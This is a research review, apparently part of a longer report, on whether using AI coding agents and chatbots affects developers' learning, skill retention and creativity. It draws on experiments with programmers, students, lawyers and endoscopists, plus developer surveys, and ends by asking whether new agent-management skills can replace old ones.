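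None of these experiments scored originality in the final test, so the results may not apply to creativity. A developer who has to explain or repair a feature they built with AI is in a similar position to the people in Argentina, and may benefit from what the AI told them. A developer who faces an unfamiliar problem during an outage is closer to someone given a new fraction problem without the AI sidebar. If that developer also gives up sooner, they might settle for the first approach that works, though nobody has tested this.

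### Weeks and months of use

Few studies follow people for long. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, reviewed research on what people retain after using AI, and found that it mostly covers minutes to weeks. The longer studies they describe have mixed results:

- In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, it was mainly the senior lawyers who did better, and the juniors had no average gain.
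- Customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant kept part of their increase in productivity when the system went down.
- Nearly 1,000 high-school students practiced math with or without GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised their practice grades by 48%, but lowered their grades on an exam without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of this loss.
- Undergraduates who used an ordinary chatbot did 0.27 standard deviations better on a test without it, and still had an advantage a week later. The later gains were larger for students who had asked it to explain concepts than for those who had it write for them.

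The patent lawyer results suggest that the people who gain most with AI may not keep the most after it is taken away. A junior lawyer can submit a much better draft without understanding why it is better, while a senior lawyer may recognize a good argument and use it again. The same could be true of developers. In the open-source data, experienced programmers were the ones who tried more new library combinations with AI, and they may also be better at remembering what was clever about those combinations.

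The support agents had good reason to remember the assistant's replies, because customers ask similar questions every day and the assistant had learned from the company's best agents. Creative workers often have less to gain from remembering an idea, because it becomes less original with reuse. A developer who learns from AI to upload photos in pieces can do the same with videos, but will look less original each time.

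Hints protected the math students but hurt the people solving word puzzles in Kumar and colleagues' study. The difference may be whether the hints left the hard part to the learner. The math tutor withheld the solution while students worked through the problem, whereas the lists of associated words supplied much of what people needed to practice. Whether an AI model "coaches" or "answers" may therefore matter less than which part of the thinking it leaves to the user.

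None of these longer studies measured originality. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) hypothesize that regular help from AI could weaken people's ability to come up with ideas, much as satellite navigation might weaken their sense of direction. They distinguish what AI adds to people's work from what it may take away from their abilities, and propose ways to measure any loss.

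### Nobody has tested this with developers

No study seems to have measured developers' creativity without AI after weeks or months of using it. The experiments on programming compared people with and without AI during the same task or a few days apart, and didn't test whether using it had changed them. Developers used more programming languages after adopting a coding agent, but this increase faded while they still had the agent, so it is evidence about whether gains last with continued access. Experiments on what developers learn while using AI take the tool away, but they measure knowledge and coding skill, not original ideas.

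A good experiment would now be hard to run because researchers can't easily find developers who have never used AI, and few professionals would agree to give it up for six months. Researchers could instead vary how developers use it. For example, they could ask a randomly chosen half of the developers at a company to write down their own approach before consulting an agent, and let the others work as they like. After three months, everyone would design a small system without AI, and judges who didn't know which group each developer was in would score the designs. This would show whether one way of using AI preserves more creativity than the other, though not whether either group would have been better off without it.

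The experiment would also have to be large. It takes about 430 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.2, about the size of the one in the better of the two fraction experiments, it would take about 780 developers. Testing everyone at the start as well as the end would reduce this to about 400, if the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.7.

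Outages could provide some evidence more easily, as they did with the support agents. Nobody chooses when a coding tool goes down, so researchers could compare what developers produce during outages with what they produce at other times. The outages would need to be long enough for developers to start something new, because they may just take a break during a short one.

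## Do developers lose skills by relying on AI?

Developers learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI does the hard parts for them, but nobody has shown that they lose skills they already have. The best experiment on programmers tested them within about an hour of first using a new library, so it doesn't show how years of using AI affect an experienced developer. The main evidence that experts lose skills comes from doctors, and a newer study of doctors didn't find a loss. It's also unclear how much a developer's creativity would suffer from weaker coding skills.

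### Losing a skill, never learning it and no longer needing it

A developer who can't fix the photo app's uploads without an AI agent may have lost the skill or may never have learned it. Riva and colleagues note that some researchers call the second case "never-skilling." A third possibility is that the developer has forgotten how to fix such bugs but works somewhere agents fix them so reliably that it makes no difference.

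In all three cases, the developer would fail the same test. Even with an earlier score for comparison, researchers would need to know whether the developer's work suffers to tell whether a loss matters.

Creativity in software probably depends on several skills that AI could affect. Domain knowledge helps developers notice problems worth solving. Breaking a problem into parts can reveal a part that could work differently, such as sending a photo in pieces instead of all at once. Debugging teaches developers how a system actually behaves. Developers also need judgment to choose between alternatives.

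Some evidence fits this account. In the bicycle-parking study, experience was the most common source of people's own creative elements, and in the open-source data, only experienced developers tried more new library combinations with AI. But these are correlations, and nobody seems to have strengthened or weakened one of these skills and then measured the originality of developers' ideas. Skill could even reduce originality, because someone who knows the standard solution well may not look for another.

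There is little research on lost abilities in general. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) looked specifically for evidence of harm and found 584 empirical papers. Only 21 were about AI, and these relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The search ended in August 2025, so it missed the experiments below.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

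In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomized experiment at Anthropic with 52 developers who used Python at least weekly. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something like a download.

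Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution if they asked. All participants then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

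People with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and people without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper puts the difference at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the second average may have been closer to 65%. In standard deviations, the difference was 0.738, with a 95% margin of error of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{26}+\frac{0.738^2}{2\times 52}} \approx 0.56.$$

The true effect could therefore be anywhere from small (0.18) to very large (1.30).

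AI didn't save much time in return. Participants with AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant, which cancelled out any time it saved them.

The gap was largest on debugging questions. The typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and people without AI ran into many more errors involving Trio's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors taught participants how the library works. Typing seems to have mattered less, since people who typed out the AI's code scored about the same as people who pasted it.

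Scores also varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
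| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who were already struggling may have been more likely to hand over the work. With groups of two to seven, one unusual person could also change an average a lot.

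This experiment measured how much people learned in a single session. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so nobody could lose any skill with it. Other researchers have sometimes confused learning less with losing skill. *Agents That Teach* (2026), a paper proposing that coding agents should help developers learn, cites a study with the same 17% gap while arguing that developers' skills are eroding. It adds that developers who fully delegated their coding showed "the steepest decline in skill formation." A single quiz can't show a decline, and in Shen and Tamkin's data, the people who kept asking AI to debug scored lower than those who delegated everything.

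The conditions may also have discouraged learning. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers asked them to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat $150. A developer who will use a library for the next year has more reason to understand it. However, an agent that writes and tests the code would leave the developer even less to do, and Shen and Tamkin expect it to reduce learning at least as much.

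### Coding agents and understanding your own code

The closest thing to a replication is *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), in which Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4.1 agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general syntax help, in snippets of up to five lines.

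The students with the agent built better games in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Nearly four in five of their prompts just copied the task's requirements. Students who checked the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted everything, but their average score was still lower than the chatbot group's.

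Everyone then had to add features to their game using only the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent did only slightly better, although they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent users did worse than the other students. That result is hard to interpret, because the adjustment compares agent users with people who wrote equally good code mostly by themselves and were probably stronger programmers. Still, this part of the experiment resembles a developer having an original idea for a program that an agent wrote. If the developer understood the code poorly, the idea would be harder to try without going back to the agent.

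Understanding your own program is different from learning a skill you can use elsewhere, and these students had no reason to expect questions about their code. In both experiments, people took in less when AI wrote the code. Neither experiment tested them again later.

### Years of practice

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses a longer record, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and competition site, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practiced. Someone who pastes in AI solutions should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries while debugging.

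Among users who hadn't reached the finals of two elite contests that prohibit AI, those whose practice showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly after ChatGPT appeared. Users who showed the pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of only 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant slowdown among users who had reached those finals. Among finalists in the university contest who had started competing after Copilot's launch, those who shifted more toward the pattern were on teams that scored higher in the AI-free final, though this could be chance (p = 0.055).

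Yao suggests that contestants who have to qualify without AI use it to support their practice, while many others use it to avoid practicing. That's plausible, but practicing on easier problems could also slow someone's progress and produce a similar pattern. The ratings come from online contests where people could have used AI, and they show only how someone ranks against other users, so they wouldn't change if everyone became worse at the same rate.

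These results are about slower improvement, not the loss of an existing skill. They also come from contest puzzles, which have known solutions, so they may have little to do with inventing a new feature.

Records of professional work are even harder to interpret. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analyzed two years of activity from 800 developers and found that those using AI wrote much more code and deleted much more. They may have deleted code while exploring alternatives or cleaning up after bad suggestions, and neither would show what they can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general gap, because workplace records don't capture learning, and experiments that can measure it don't reach workplace scale. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

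### When AI helps people learn

AI can also improve what people know after they stop using it. In one experiment from Riva and colleagues' review, undergraduates learned more with an ordinary chatbot, and the experiment's details help explain why the developers learned less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) describe how, in spring 2025, they gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI and had ChatGPT accounts with GPT-4o. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the college library.

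Students who had access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who did not on a test taken without AI immediately afterward. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules on the first test, but none did on the test a week later. Excluding those who admitted breaking the rules reduces the immediate gain to 0.15.

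Contractor and Reyes then read the chat logs to see what students used AI for. The table compares each group with students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Essay with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test right away | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | 61% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| For tutoring and writing | 27% | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
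| To do the writing | 9% | 1.50 | −0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

Students who had AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone on the test a week later. Those who used AI as a tutor gained less at first but kept most of that gain. This fits the pattern among the developers, but the group that had AI write for them probably included only six or seven people, and the students, like the developers, chose how to use AI.

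Better evidence comes from experiments that steer people toward a particular way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, steering learners toward doing the thinking themselves raised their later test scores. In another, a specially designed tutor worked no better than ChatGPT. In the last, written advice reduced how often students pasted in questions but didn't improve their exam results. So how people use AI seems to matter, but telling them to use it well isn't always enough.

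One reason AI helped the students but hurt the developers may be that more of the developers handed over the work. Of the developers whose AI use Shen and Tamkin could classify, half fell into the three low-scoring groups. But even the developers who asked AI for explanations did only about as well as people without it, while students who used it as a tutor did better.

The tasks probably explain more of the difference. Using AI for some of their writing left the students with a larger share of their time for reading and searching for information, which prepared them well for a test of facts and concepts. The developers used AI for some of their coding, so they didn't encounter the errors that would have prepared them for questions about debugging. The incentives differed too. The students' task was to learn, correct answers earned them lottery tickets, and most used all of their time, whereas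 the developers were trying to finish quickly.

A developer could therefore benefit from asking AI to explain an unfamiliar field, such as how delivery companies plan routes, but still learn little about a software library if AI writes the code that uses it. Knowledge of another field may be more useful than knowledge of a library for finding an original idea. Neither experiment tested whether people had more original ideas afterward.

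### Doctors who had AI to help them look

The main case of possible skill loss among experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the video screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors performed worse without AI after being exposed to it.

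In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four centers in Poland. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for other differences between the procedures.

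A fall of this size could be serious for patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never had AI. The patients, the season or other conditions at the centers may have differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment missed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the AI pointing things out.

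A newer study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimeters.

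| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and after it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The study could have missed a small loss of skill, because some of the inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase and doctors may have improved with ordinary practice.

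Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they did the procedures without it. Their loss of skill may therefore disappear once they stop using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a Japanese study in which detection without AI didn't decline over three years.

This medical evidence doesn't transfer easily to programming. The colonoscopy systems draw attention to something on a screen but don't generate anything, and the doctor still performs the procedure. A coding agent may take over the whole task, so a developer could lose more practice than an endoscopist does. But developers can stop, test the code and try again, whereas an endoscopist may pass a growth in a moment and never know. Spotting a growth also has little to do with having ideas. The medical evidence is a reason to test experienced developers without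 AI, but we can't predict the result from it.

### What developers report and fear

In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), many developers said that AI helped them learn faster, but worried about relying on it too much, having gaps in their knowledge and becoming worse at solving problems. Some described giving every error to ChatGPT instead of learning to debug. Others thought that correcting the AI's suggestions also took creative problem-solving.

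More recent studies describe similar fears. Participants in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) worried about losing their expertise and about which skills would still be worth having, though they raised concerns about whether software careers would survive more than twice as often. In *Coding With AI* (2025), which draws partly on videos of interviews and discussions, practitioners worry that beginners will miss the practice that builds problem-solving skills.

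These reports are useful for deciding what to study, but they aren't evidence of loss. People are poor judges of how AI has affected their own knowledge. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI rated their knowledge about the same as students without it, even though they scored higher on the test. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured gain was 3.9. Developers could just as easily overestimate a loss, especially when their jobs seem at risk.

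Developers could also fail to notice a loss of skill, because someone who always has an agent available may go months without trying to work alone. But people sometimes do notice. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who had used AI said they felt "lazy" and still had gaps in their understanding, and the quiz results suggest that many were right.

### Can new skills replace the old ones?

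Developers who write less code may get better at specifying what they want, directing agents and reviewing the results. If software work now requires those skills, losing some of the old ones may be a reasonable trade. Few developers need to remember the exact syntax of every command, and forgetting it probably doesn't make them less creative. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for this reason.

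Some evidence suggests that the work is changing in this direction. In *Skills for the future software profession*, Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) summarize two discussions among researchers and practitioners in New York and Singapore, who thought that checking software was becoming more important as agents took over writing it. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) concludes that engineers increasingly manage agents and that the most experienced perceive the largest change. In the Microsoft survey, Choudhuri and colleagues found some developers learning new skills with AI. Others were writing down standards and background knowledge they had kept in their heads, so that agents could use them.

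Creativity may even become a larger part of the job. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites a survey of software industry experts in South Korea, who said employers now mainly want creative problem-solving, the ability to use AI and an understanding of the subject area. Employers used to prioritize technical coding skills. However, the survey doesn't show that working with AI helps people develop the skills employers now want.

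None of these studies tested whether developers get better at directing or reviewing agents with practice, or whether that improvement makes up for any skills they lose. The new skills probably overlap with the old ones. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who already knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better, though their games were no better than other students'. Debugging, where developers with AI fell furthest behind, is also how they find mistakes in an agent's work.

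The same is probably true of creative judgment, because a developer who doesn't know the alternatives may settle for an ordinary design. Epoch AI's tests suggest that leaving the choice to the model is risky for now.

Experienced developers built up this knowledge before they had agents, and they can probably let some routine skills fade without much harm. *Coding With AI* describes how new engineers have usually started with single functions and small applications before working on whole systems, but agents can now do much of that early work. Someone who starts by reviewing an agent's code might learn faster, because they see many more solutions than they could write themselves. But they might also learn to approve code without finding out why a design fails.
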